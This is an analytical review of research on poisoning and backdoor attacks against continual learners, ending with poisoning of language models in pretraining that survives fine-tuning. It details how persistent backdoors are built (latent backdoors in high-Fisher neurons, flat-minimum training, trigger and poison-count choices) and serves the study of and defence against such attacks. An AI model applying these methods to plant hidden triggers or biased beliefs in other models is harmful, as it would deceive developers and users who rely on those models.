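A strong pull towards $v=0$ would remove most of what the model learned from the poison, but it would not restore task A, which needs a positive $u$. If task C instead contained correctly labelled A samples, $v$ would be 1 and $k$ would be their share of the data. With $u_B=-0.33$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a share of about 2% would be enough to make $u$ positive again. In this example, a much smaller share of correct samples can undo the damage from a 10% poison rate, provided the operator still has them.

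### What the EWC backdoor experiments measured

The paper by Umer and colleagues is the one most often cited for the claim that continual learners retain poison. They trained an EWC network with two hidden layers on permuted MNIST and split MNIST, each with five tasks. The attacker added a trigger, a grey 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, to 1% of a task's training images and gave those images a false label. The attack always targeted task 1, whose own training data stayed clean.

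The attacker poisoned tasks 2 to 5 in the sustained version of the attack, tasks 4 and 5 in the short-term version, and only task 5 in the acute version. If each permuted MNIST task has 60,000 images, that means about 2,400, 1,200 and 600 poisoned images, respectively. On split MNIST, it means about 480, 240 and 120.

To measure the effect, Umer and colleagues added the trigger to 10%, 25% or 50% of the test images of task 1 and reported accuracy on the whole mixture. That mixes two quantities, which are easy to separate. If half of the test images carry the trigger, then

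$$\text{accuracy with trigger}=2\times\text{mixed accuracy}-\text{accuracy without trigger}.$$

For the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, this gives $2\times 68.64-97.97=39.3\%$. The 25% mixture also gives 39%, and the 10% mixture 38%. The next table shows the results for all three versions, in per cent, calculated from the 50% mixtures.

| Version | Permuted, no trigger | Permuted, trigger | Split, no trigger | Split, trigger |
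|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 98 | 39 | 99 | 54 |
| Short-term | 98 | 83 | 98 | 54 |
| Acute | 98 | 85 | 96 | 54 |

Umer and colleagues conclude that the attacker gains complete control of the model, but on permuted MNIST only the sustained attack came fairly close to that. The false label was always "0", so a trigger that always produced it would leave only the real zeros correctly classified, or about 10% of a random selection of test images. Under the acute attack, the model still classified 85% of the triggered images correctly.

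The paper's argument for control is that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of test images with the trigger. Any trigger that causes errors at a steady rate, even a weak one, would have this effect, because increasing the share of such images lowers average accuracy proportionally.

The split MNIST results are harder to interpret. The only answers in task 1 are 0 and 1, and the MNIST test set contains 980 zeros and 1,135 ones. If the triggered images were a random selection of these, a model that answered "1" to all of them would get 54% right, and one that answered "0" would get 46% right. The measured 54% could therefore mean that the trigger fully determines the answer, but that answer would be "1", while the attacker's false label was "0", the first digit of the pair. If only ones carried the trigger, 54% would mean that the attack failed on more than half of them. A count of the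 model's answers would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only accuracy.

The acute attack lowered mixed accuracy on split MNIST slightly more than the sustained one, to 75.1% compared with 76.1%. The difference comes from images without the trigger, on which the model scored 96.4% after the acute attack and 98.6% after the sustained one. Accuracy on triggered images was 54% after both, so the result doesn't support Umer and colleagues' suggestion that the trigger works better when the attacker links it to fewer false labels.

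"Forgetting" is also a misleading name for what happened on permuted MNIST. Without the trigger, accuracy on task 1 was 98% in all three versions, the same as without any poison. The model could still do the old task, but it had learned a false association that affected some images with the square.

The paper states that the model won't forget the misinformation over time, but the last task contains poison in every version, so no clean training follows. The closest thing to evidence of retention is the gap on permuted MNIST, where accuracy on triggered images was 39% in the sustained version and 83% in the short-term version. The two results should have been similar if the model had forgotten the poison from tasks 2 and 3 by the end. However, fresh poison in tasks 4 and 5 may have maintained an association that clean data would have erased, and the paper gives no error margins.

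A later experiment in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) comes much closer to complete control. The trigger is a frame five pixels wide around the edge of the image, brightened by 3% of the full range. People can't see it, but it covers 460 of the 784 pixels, compared with nine for the grey square. The attacker adds it to 1% of task 5 only, again with the false label "0". The test then adds the frame to every task 1 image except the zeros.

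| Learner, rotated MNIST | Task 1, no attack | Task 1, poison in task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Online EWC | 87 | 11 |
| SI | 88 | 14 |
| Generative replay | 95 | 11 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 97 | 11 |

About 10% of the test images are zeros, so these figures mean that the model gave the attacker's answer for almost every image with the frame. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* used a similar frame in tasks 2 to 5 and got nearly the same accuracies, 10% to 12%. With this trigger, one poisoned task of about 600 images was enough, and repeating the poison added little.

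The difference from the grey square may be partly due to the stream of tasks. A link learned in task 5 probably carries over to task 1 more easily when the tasks differ only by a rotation than when each has its own pixel order. Umer and Polikar describe task relatedness as something the attacker exploits.

Their results also show why replay is a poor defence against a backdoor. None of the correctly labelled imitations of task 1 images has the frame, so they don't contradict the rule that an image with the frame is a "0", and the network can learn both the correct labels and the rule.

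Like the earlier paper, this one doesn't test retention. It shows only that the attack works immediately after the poisoned task.

### Which experiments continue with clean tasks

Most of the attacks that target an old task have the same gap. The table lists where the poison was and how many clean tasks followed before the final test.

| Experiment | Poisoned tasks | Clean tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
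| Umer and colleagues | 2–5, 4–5 or 5 of 5 | None |
| *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting* | 2–5 of 5 | None |
| Umer and Polikar | 5 of 5 | None |
| Li and Ditzler (2022) | All after the first | None |
| Li and Ditzler (2023), *PACOL* | 4–5 of 5 | None |
| Han and colleagues | 5 of 5 | None |
| Abbasi and colleagues, main experiments | The last | None |
| Kang and colleagues | Each in turn | None |
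| Guo and colleagues, latent backdoor | One, usually the first | Usually 4 or 9 |

An attacker has a practical reason to poison the last task, since the damage is greatest just before the operator deploys the model. Experiments that poison the last task are therefore a reasonable way to show how much harm a few samples can do, but they don't test whether the harm would survive even one more clean task. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned a single task and then continued training on clean ones, so their final accuracies also provide some evidence about whether the harm persists.

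### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that last

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested whether a backdoor survives later training by putting one in the first task of a stream and tracking its success rate, the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label, as the model learned further tasks. Their paper, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

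Guo and colleagues first tested three existing backdoor attacks on split CIFAR-10, using ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. BadNets uses a fixed patch as its trigger, a dynamic attack varies the patch from image to image, and a clean-label attack uses a faint pattern. Under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), their average success rates over the five tasks were 75%, 74% and 73%, and the rates fell as the model trained on later tasks. The decline was similar under generative replay.

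Maps of which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer show when each attack failed. At first the map for a photograph of a dog highlighted the trigger in the corner, and the model answered "cat". As the model learned more tasks, the highlighted area moved to the dog's face and the answer became correct again. Under generative replay this happened at task 2 for the clean-label attack, task 3 for BadNets and task 4 for the dynamic attack.

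The paper's conclusion that existing backdoors do not persist is too strong. If a backdoor's success rate starts at 100% and averages 75% over five tasks, it must average about 69% over the last four, and a steady decline would end near 50%. Such a backdoor weakens, but an attacker who needs only one success could still use it.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats the backdoor as a separate task, which the model learns within a few passes through the data, before it has learned the main task well. This may explain the decline, since later training can cause catastrophic forgetting of the backdoor, as it can for any other task. The decline also occurs outside image data. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies continual learners for graph data, attributes the weakness of earlier attacks partly to backdoor decay and partly to visible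 damage to old tasks.

A weakened backdoor can become effective again. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a backdoor in a language model had a 67% success rate after training on other tasks alone, but persisted fully when that training also replayed data from the original task.

Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors to last. Both alter the calculation of the loss, so neither is an attack by data alone.

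In the blind backdoor, the attacker plants altered code in a software library that the operator uses for training. The code adds triggers to some samples and adds a term for them to the loss:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,L(x^{+},y^{+}).$$

Here $(x,y)$ are clean samples, $(x^{+},y^{+})$ are samples with the trigger and the false label, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the backdoor, not the strength of EWC's penalty. A constraint also limits how much this combined loss may rise on earlier tasks. The altered code runs in every task, so it keeps protecting the backdoor during later training. The blind backdoor is therefore closer to repeated injection than to an effect that survives clean training.

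The latent backdoor is the real test. The attacker controls the training of one task, for example by publishing a pretrained model that others will build on, and all later tasks use clean data and unaltered code. The loss for the attacker's task is

$$L(x^{+},y^{+})+\max\big(0,\;L(x,y)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term trains the model to respond to the trigger. The second applies only when the loss on clean samples exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which keeps accuracy on clean samples acceptable. The attacker also directly changes the weights of selected neurons, choosing those with high values in the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. EWC protects weights according to the same measure, so it also protects the neurons that hold the trigger.

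Guo and colleagues tested the latent backdoor on two kinds of network, three streams and six learners. The learners include XdG, which activates a different set of neurons for each task, and A-GEM, which stores old samples and constrains updates to preserve earlier knowledge. The attacker added a fixed trigger to 5% of the images in task 1, which is 600 images on split MNIST, 3,000 on permuted MNIST and 500 on split CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack's success rates on ResNet18, in per cent.

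| Stream | SI | EWC | XdG | LwF | Generative replay | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 93 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 90 |
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 93 | 89 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 85 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 90 | 90 | 82 | 90 | 89 | 93 |

Across both networks, the rate was at least 90% in 26 of the 36 combinations and never below 82%. The paper doesn't specify whether the later rates were measured on images from the poisoned task or from each new one. If they were measured on new tasks, they reflect how well the trigger carries over to images the attacker never tampered with, as well as how long it lasts.

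The latent backdoor also fades, but slowly. When the attacker attacked at different points in the stream, the success rate under EWC fell by an average of less than 2 percentage points per task on split MNIST and less than 1.4 on permuted MNIST. Under A-GEM it fell by about 0.8 points or less on both. At 1.4 points per task, nine further tasks would lower the success rate by about 13 points. In a test on text, with ten tasks of two newsgroup topics each, the rate averaged 93.4% and ended at 85%. No stream had more than ten tasks, so these results don't cover dozens of updates.

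The attacks also evaded the existing backdoor defences that the researchers tested, after they had adapted the attacks to them.

In the most informative experiment, Guo and colleagues used A-GEM on split CIFAR-10 and embedded the trigger either in important neurons or in randomly chosen ones, repeating the experiment with 20 random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the trigger was in important neurons, but when it was in random ones, the loss rose sharply from task 2 and the attack failed. Persistence therefore depends on which weights the attacker chooses, and someone who only supplies data can't choose them directly.

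The reason seems to be that later tasks barely use those neurons. Guo and colleagues found at most 6.4% overlap between the sets of neurons that different tasks rely on. The 200 neurons most important to task 1 changed by an average of 0.05 during later training, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. (The appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, but the gap is wide either way.) These neurons behave much like $u$ in the worked example, which stays where the poison left it because nothing in the third task changes it.

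BadNets, the dynamic attack and the clean-label attack all lost strength within a few tasks. These are the relevant results for an attacker who can only supply data.

### Flat minima

A backdoor can also last even though the weights around it change. Suppose training has reached a minimum $w$ of the loss on triggered images, and later tasks move each parameter $i$ by $\delta_i$. Ignoring interactions between parameters, the loss becomes approximately

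$$L_{trig}(w+\delta)\approx L_{trig}(w)+\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss along parameter $i$. Take a single parameter that moves by 0.5, and a starting loss near zero. If the minimum is sharp, with $h=10$, the loss rises to 1.25 and the probability of the attacker's label drops to about 29%. If it is flat, with $h=0.1$, the loss rises to 0.0125 and the probability stays at about 99%. EWC helps a backdoor survive by keeping the movement small, while a flat minimum makes the same movement harmless.

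Pham, Ta and colleagues, in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, built an attack on this idea. The attacker trains the model in two stages, first on a mixture of clean and poisoned data with a method that seeks flat minima, then on clean data alone. The second stage imitates the cleaning the victim might attempt, and some versions include a continual learning method such as EWC to preserve the backdoor. The victim then trains the finished model for 50 passes on a clean set, 5% of the original training images.

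On CIFAR-10, the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from 99.6% to 1.8% after this cleaning. The next table shows which part of the attack mattered, using the same trigger and cleaning.

| How the attacker trained the model | Success rate after cleaning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% |
| Flat minimum only | 3.1% |
| Clean second stage with EWC only | 40.5% |
| Both | 100% |

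Flatness alone had almost no effect, so it only partly explains why the backdoor survives. It probably works with the second stage because that stage moves the model deeper into a region where clean training and the backdoor are compatible. Pham and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning initially produced much smaller gradients in these models than in ordinary backdoored ones, so the victim's training changed them less at first.

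When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time after cleaning. But as with the latent backdoor, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. The victim's clean images also come from the same classes as before, whereas a continual learner would go on to learn new ones.

In the same experiments, backdoor survival depended heavily on the learning rate used in later training. On a set of German traffic signs, an ordinary BadNets backdoor still succeeded 93.3% of the time after clean fine-tuning at one learning rate, but only 3.1% of the time when the researchers doubled the learning rate. Accuracy on clean images was about 97% in both cases.

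## Damage to tasks learned after the poison

Poison can also harm tasks that the learner has not trained on yet. The training data for those tasks is clean, but the learner starts them with parameters that the poison has already changed. Such an attack reduces plasticity. It may distort the features the network has learned, teach the network a false cue, or tie the label of a future class to the wrong images.

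### Distorted features

The last layer of a classifier uses features, the patterns that the earlier layers have learned to detect. A new task usually reuses many of these features, so bad features from one task can make the next task harder to learn.

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, they started with all the labels wrong and gradually corrected them. Final accuracy on the training images was almost the same as without the alteration, but test accuracy was significantly lower, even after 1,500 passes through correct data.

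Igl and colleagues attribute this to "legacy features", old features that a network tends to keep because they are good enough for the new data, even if better ones are available. To test this, they trained a network on altered data, then measured how useful its features were by retraining only the last layer on correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that gave around 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy.

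Blurred images have a similar effect. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred all the CIFAR-10 images at the start of training. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur, despite 160 further passes through sharp images. Blurring images later in training did little or no harm. Replacing the images with random noise was less harmful than blurring them, which fits the idea that half-useful features do the most damage.

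The network recovered quickly when the researchers had permuted the labels. This doesn't contradict the results of Igl and colleagues, who assigned wrong labels at random. A permutation gives all cats the same wrong label, so the network can still learn what cats have in common.

In both sets of experiments, the later data came from the same ten classes, but a continual learner usually moves on to new ones. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) comes closer to that situation, with a mathematical model in which training on certain tasks damages the learning of new ones. The damage depends on how the tasks are related and how long the earlier training lasts.

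### False cues

A false cue is a property that predicts the label in the poisoned task but is unrelated to the class itself, such as blur that appears only in pictures of deer. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) uses linear regression to show why a model may keep relying on a false cue. Each training example changes the weights only in the direction of its own input. If the later data never varies in the direction of the cue, training on it doesn't change how much the model relies on the cue.

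Suitable later data can weaken a cue. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), changing the strength of a false correlation in the later data from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half on a set of face photographs, without hurting performance. To do this, an operator has to know which cue to correct.

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained models on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence, with a false cue in the first. In that task, up to 99% of the images in half the classes were grey, and the same share of images in the other classes were in colour. The nine later tasks had no such imbalance. To measure bias, they switched correctly classified images between grey and colour and counted how often the model then got them wrong. On the tenth task, models that had started with the biased task always had a higher rate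 of these errors than models that had not.

Accuracy on the tenth task was roughly the same with and without the biased start, so a false cue can last through nine clean tasks without lowering ordinary accuracy. These experiments had no attacker, but an attacker could create the same imbalance deliberately.

### BASE and BAIT

In the single-task attacks that Pawlak and colleagues study, the attacker applies an ordinary image corruption, in most experiments Gaussian blur, and keeps the correct labels. The BASE attack corrupts every image in the task. BAIT corrupts every image in only half of the classes, so the corruption becomes a false cue. If the task contains deer and dogs, for example, the attacker blurs all the deer images, and the network can tell the two classes apart by sharpness alone.

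The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. They split CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten each, and Tiny ImageNet into a first task of 100 classes and five more of 20 each. They poisoned task 3 on CIFAR-10 and task 4 on the other two datasets, so two clean tasks always followed. The model had to choose among all the classes it had seen so far. The table shows the average final accuracy (%) on those two later tasks over five runs. LwM is related to LwF and, like LwF, preserves the old model's outputs.

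| Learner and data | No poison | BASE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Joint training, CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 50.2 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 62.3 |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| LwM, CIFAR-10 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| LwM, CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 29.5 | 24.9 |
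| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 56.8 |

With LwF, BAIT lowered accuracy on the later tasks by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100, although it corrupts only half as many images as BASE. In joint training, neither attack harmed accuracy on the classes from those tasks. The paper gives no error margins, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. This holds for the tasks the attacker didn't touch, but not always for the average over all tasks. On CIFAR-10, BASE lowered the overall average by 18.2 points in joint training and by 2.7 with LwF. The difference comes from the poisoned task, where accuracy fell from 93.6% to 0.1% in joint training and from 50.2% to 39.9% with LwF. In joint training only the poisoned classes are blurred, so the network can learn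 that a sharp image never belongs to them, and all the test images are sharp. In sequential training every image in the poisoned task is blurred, so the network has no sharp images to contrast them with until the next task.

BASE can harm later tasks more than BAIT does. On Tiny ImageNet, later tasks dropped 7.3 points under BASE and 3.9 under BAIT. The researchers report that mixing five corruptions weakens both attacks, and the overall averages on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. But on the later tasks, the mixed version of BASE did more damage than plain BASE, 3.6 points compared with 1.1. This may be because giving different classes different corruptions turns the corruptions into false cues again.

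The experiments also give evidence on whether the damage lasts, because the researchers measured accuracy on earlier tasks both right after the poisoned task and at the end. On Tiny ImageNet with LwF, BASE initially lowered that accuracy from 39.8% to 21.2%, a relative drop of 47%. Two clean tasks later, it was 12.5%, compared with 23.0% without poison. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but the relative drop was still 46%, so clean training on new classes had repaired almost none of the damage.

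### Why EWC was different

With EWC, neither attack clearly harmed the later tasks, and BASE raised accuracy on them by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10. That rise is weak evidence of robustness, because the EWC learner averaged only 18.2% over all five tasks without poison. The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence, because the clean learner had plenty of accuracy to lose. It reached 57.2% on the later tasks, and BAIT lowered that by only 0.4 points.

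EWC did not protect the learner in general. On CIFAR-10, BAIT reduced the learner's final accuracy on the tasks it had learned before the poison from 11.6% to 3.7%.

The methods that suffered on later tasks, LwF and LwM, both use the old model's responses to new images as a training target. If the old model has learned to associate sharp images with one of the poisoned task's classes, it may give that class a high score on the next task's sharp images. The operator then trains the new model to reproduce those scores. EWC doesn't train on the old model's responses. Pawlak and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their analysis of the model's mistakes. After a BAIT attack on CIFAR-10, the model almost never chose the blurred class and chose the sharp class from the same task far too often.

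These mistakes leave the cause of the damage uncertain. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the false cue makes later tasks harder to learn. Alternatively, the network may learn good features for the new classes, but its last layer may score the sharp class from the poisoned task too highly. The researchers plotted the network's outputs and found that they had not collapsed into a single cluster, but such plots can't show which explanation is right. Retraining only the last layer on clean images of every class, as Igl and colleagues did, would help. If accuracy on the later tasks recovered, the features were probably sound.

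Lee and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. On CIFAR-100, they gave the model each image's task identity, so classes from different tasks did not compete, and the false cue did not change accuracy. But their cue was colour rather than blur, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How many images BAIT needs

In a ten-class CIFAR-100 task, BAIT corrupts all 500 training images in each of five classes (2,500 images, or 5% of the full training set). The attack was much less effective when Pawlak and colleagues corrupted only 80% of the images in those classes (2,000 images, or 4% of the full set). In further tests, the threshold appeared to be about 90% of each affected class. Below that, the loss of accuracy was negligible even with the strongest corruption.

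A simple calculation shows why a few clean images matter so much. Suppose the attacker blurs a share $s$ of the images in half the classes and none in the rest. The chance that a sharp training image belongs to one of the attacked classes is

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

At $s=0.8$, about 17% of the sharp images belong to the attacked classes, so the network still has to learn what those classes look like when sharp. At $s=1$, none do. The training data then contains no exceptions to the rule that a sharp image never belongs to those classes, and nothing in the task penalizes the network for using that rule.

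The corruption must also be strong enough to damage other tasks. At the lowest of five severity levels, it had a negligible effect on them and acted much like the small random changes that operators deliberately make to training images. Greater severity did more damage but made the poison easier to detect.

An attacker who knows only the current task and does not optimise the changes therefore needs to control nearly all of several classes, rather than a few samples. In PACOL, about 240 mislabelled images caused severe forgetting of an old task, but that attacker had examples of the old task.

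### Penalty strength and the position of the poison

A heavier LwF penalty shifts some of BAIT's damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, while the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. They explain that a less plastic model learns less from the poison, and that a model with fixed weights would be immune. The loss on earlier tasks may have grown partly because the stronger penalty had preserved more for the attack to destroy.

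Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since false cues carried over to later tasks more strongly when the method favoured stability. The biased task's place in the sequence can explain the difference. Let $b$ be the model's reliance on a false cue, from 0 to 1. The poisoned task pulls $b$ towards 1 with strength $p$, a later clean task pulls $b$ towards 0 with strength $k$, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps $b$ near its value at the end of the previous task.

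If the poison is in the first task, there is no older knowledge to protect and so no penalty, and $b$ reaches 1. If it comes later, the penalty resists it. After one clean task, the two cases give

$$b_{\text{first}}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+k},\qquad b_{\text{later}}=\frac{p}{p+\lambda}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+k}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $k=0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1 and then to 5 increases $b_{\text{first}}$ from 0.67 to 0.91 and then 0.98, and reduces $b_{\text{later}}$ from 0.48 to 0.30 and then 0.09. A strong penalty preserves a cue from the first task but stops the model from fully learning one that arrives later. These numbers are invented, and LwF's penalty applies to outputs rather than parameters, but the pattern matches both sets of experiments. Lee and colleagues also noticed that models with low plasticity did not fully learn biases that appeared only in the middle of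 a stream.

The same reasoning suggests that poisoning the first task harms later learning the most. When Pawlak and colleagues applied BAIT to each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn, poisoning the first did by far the most damage. Achille and colleagues found that blur early in training can permanently impair a network's features, which is another reason to expect this result. Pawlak and colleagues consider poisoning the first task less worrying in practice because the operator usually has more control over that task, or over the model's starting parameters, than over later data.

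### Keeping clean samples

A store of 2,000 old images was enough to prevent the damage to later tasks. With ordinary training plus this store, accuracy on the later CIFAR-10 tasks was 86.4% without poison and 86.9% under both BASE and BAIT. On CIFAR-100, where the store holds only about 20 images per class by the end, accuracy on the later tasks was 64.3% without poison, 64.7% under BASE and 64.2% under BAIT. The poison did not damage the earlier tasks either.

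Even with the store, the poisoned task's final accuracy under BASE fell from 74.8% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to zero on CIFAR-100, much as it did in joint training. The network probably learned from the sharp images in the store that the poisoned classes are always blurred.

Pawlak and colleagues admit that their set-up favours replay. The attacker can poison only one task, so every image stored from earlier tasks is clean when the model learns the poisoned one. An operator with several untrustworthy suppliers could not be sure that its stored images were clean.

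### Why validation accuracy looked normal

A validation set split from a poisoned batch contains the same corruption. In a two-class task under BAIT, a model could in principle score perfectly on that set by using sharpness alone.

Pawlak and colleagues compared this validation accuracy with accuracy on clean test images, which a real operator would not have. The two were almost the same for unpoisoned tasks. For poisoned tasks, validation accuracy stayed reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much lower. On CIFAR-100 with LwF, clean accuracy on the poisoned task right after training was 78.9% without an attack, 64.4% under BASE and 52.2% under BAIT. They therefore propose a detector that uses changes inside the network instead of validation accuracy.

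Although validation accuracy is normal, a person looking through the batch might well notice that every image in half the classes is blurred.

### Giving current images a future label

*Catastrophic Learning*, published in August 2026, describes a more direct way to block future learning. In the label-exchange attack, Kluss and Bunzel relabel every image of the current class as a class that the learner will meet later. For example, they label every handwritten 2 as "9". When the real nines arrive, the learner already associates their label with twos. Unlike label flipping against an old task, which contradicts what the learner has learned, this attack teaches it a false association before it has seen any correct examples.

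The attacker doesn't need access to the model but must know the label of a future class. Kluss and Bunzel call this kind of poison a "learning blocker". Pawlak and colleagues had already studied attacks on plasticity, though Kluss and Bunzel believed that no one had.

Each stream had ten tasks with one class each. On MNIST, the researchers tested iCaRL with 36 pairs of poisoned and future classes, running each pair ten times with the attack and ten times without. Accuracy on the future class fell in every pair, by up to 62 percentage points, and the number of tasks between the two classes made no consistent difference. On CIFAR-10, they always targeted the next class. The attack lowered DER's accuracy by up to 40 points and also strongly affected ER-ACE and iCaRL, except for one label.

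iCaRL's classification method may explain part of its loss. It stores examples of each class, averages their features, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. If the examples labelled "9" include both twos and nines, their average lies between the two, and a real nine may be closer to the average for another digit.

The attack has a poison rate of 100%, relabeling every image in the task, about 6,000 on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Kluss and Bunzel leave poisoning smaller subsets to future research. An operator who knows which class is due can easily catch the attack, because the expected label never appears. The software library the researchers used sorts and checks the data automatically, and they needed several attempts to get around this.

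They also tried the reverse, keeping the current label but replacing every image with one from a future class. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy on the future class by up to 60 points. The loss was largest when the attacker poisoned the first task and targeted the last, and smaller when the two tasks were closer together. On CIFAR-10, where the target was always the next task, accuracy on it fell in only some cases for iCaRL and ER-ACE and did not fall for DER.

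Kluss and Bunzel's clean-label attacks had much less effect on the next class. Moving the altered images closer to that class in the model's representation left DER's accuracy on the class unchanged and improved iCaRL's in five of eight cases. Moving them farther away lowered accuracy by up to about 10 points in some cases but raised it sharply in others.

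## Poisoning of language models trained in stages

Large language models also train in stages on different data, so they may share some of the weaknesses of continual image classifiers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The developer may later continue pretraining on newer text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, such as DPO, often follows, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks.

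Outsiders can tamper with pretraining text far more easily than with the later data, which developers usually select themselves. Besides expired domains and Wikipedia, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion interfaces as another possible route. The danger of these attacks therefore depends largely on whether poison from pretraining survives clean training in the later stages.

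### In what sense the stages are tasks

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses $SFT(\pi)$ for a starting model $\pi$ after supervised fine-tuning and $RL(SFT(\pi))$ for that model after subsequent reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the previous stage's parameters and trains on its own dataset, usually without the earlier data. In this respect, the stages are a short sequence of tasks, as in continual learning.

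Developers who train a language model in stages intend it to forget some of what it learned earlier. They fine-tune it to change how it responds to text it can already process, and they use safety training to suppress some of what it learned in pretraining. In split MNIST, by contrast, an operator who teaches a classifier the digits 8 and 9 wants it to go on recognising 0 and 1.

Pretraining is closer to joint training than to a sequence of tasks, because developers shuffle documents on all subjects together. A poisoned document has clean ones before and after it, often on the same subject. Continued pretraining on new text is the stage most like a continual learner's next task.

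### What survived fine-tuning in 2024

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers wrote these documents as chat transcripts in other models' formats, since an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use. They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using SFT and DPO on clean data.

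| Attack | Intended behaviour | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favouring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
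| Jailbreaking | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

The jailbreaking attack failed, but the poisoned models still often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. Clean models did not do this when shown the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn coherent harmful answers. The attack may also have failed because the clean fine-tuning data included safe answers to the same kind of harmful request, drawn from the same dataset as the requests in the poison.

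Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the fine-tuned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. They have no success rate from before fine-tuning for most of the attacks, so the results show that an effect remained but not how much of it fine-tuning removed.

The denial-of-service attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the training text poisoned as with 0.1%, and it still clearly survived fine-tuning at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters.

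### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute varied the number of poisoned documents separately from the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

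Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, and random text scores very high. In these tests, an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

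The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

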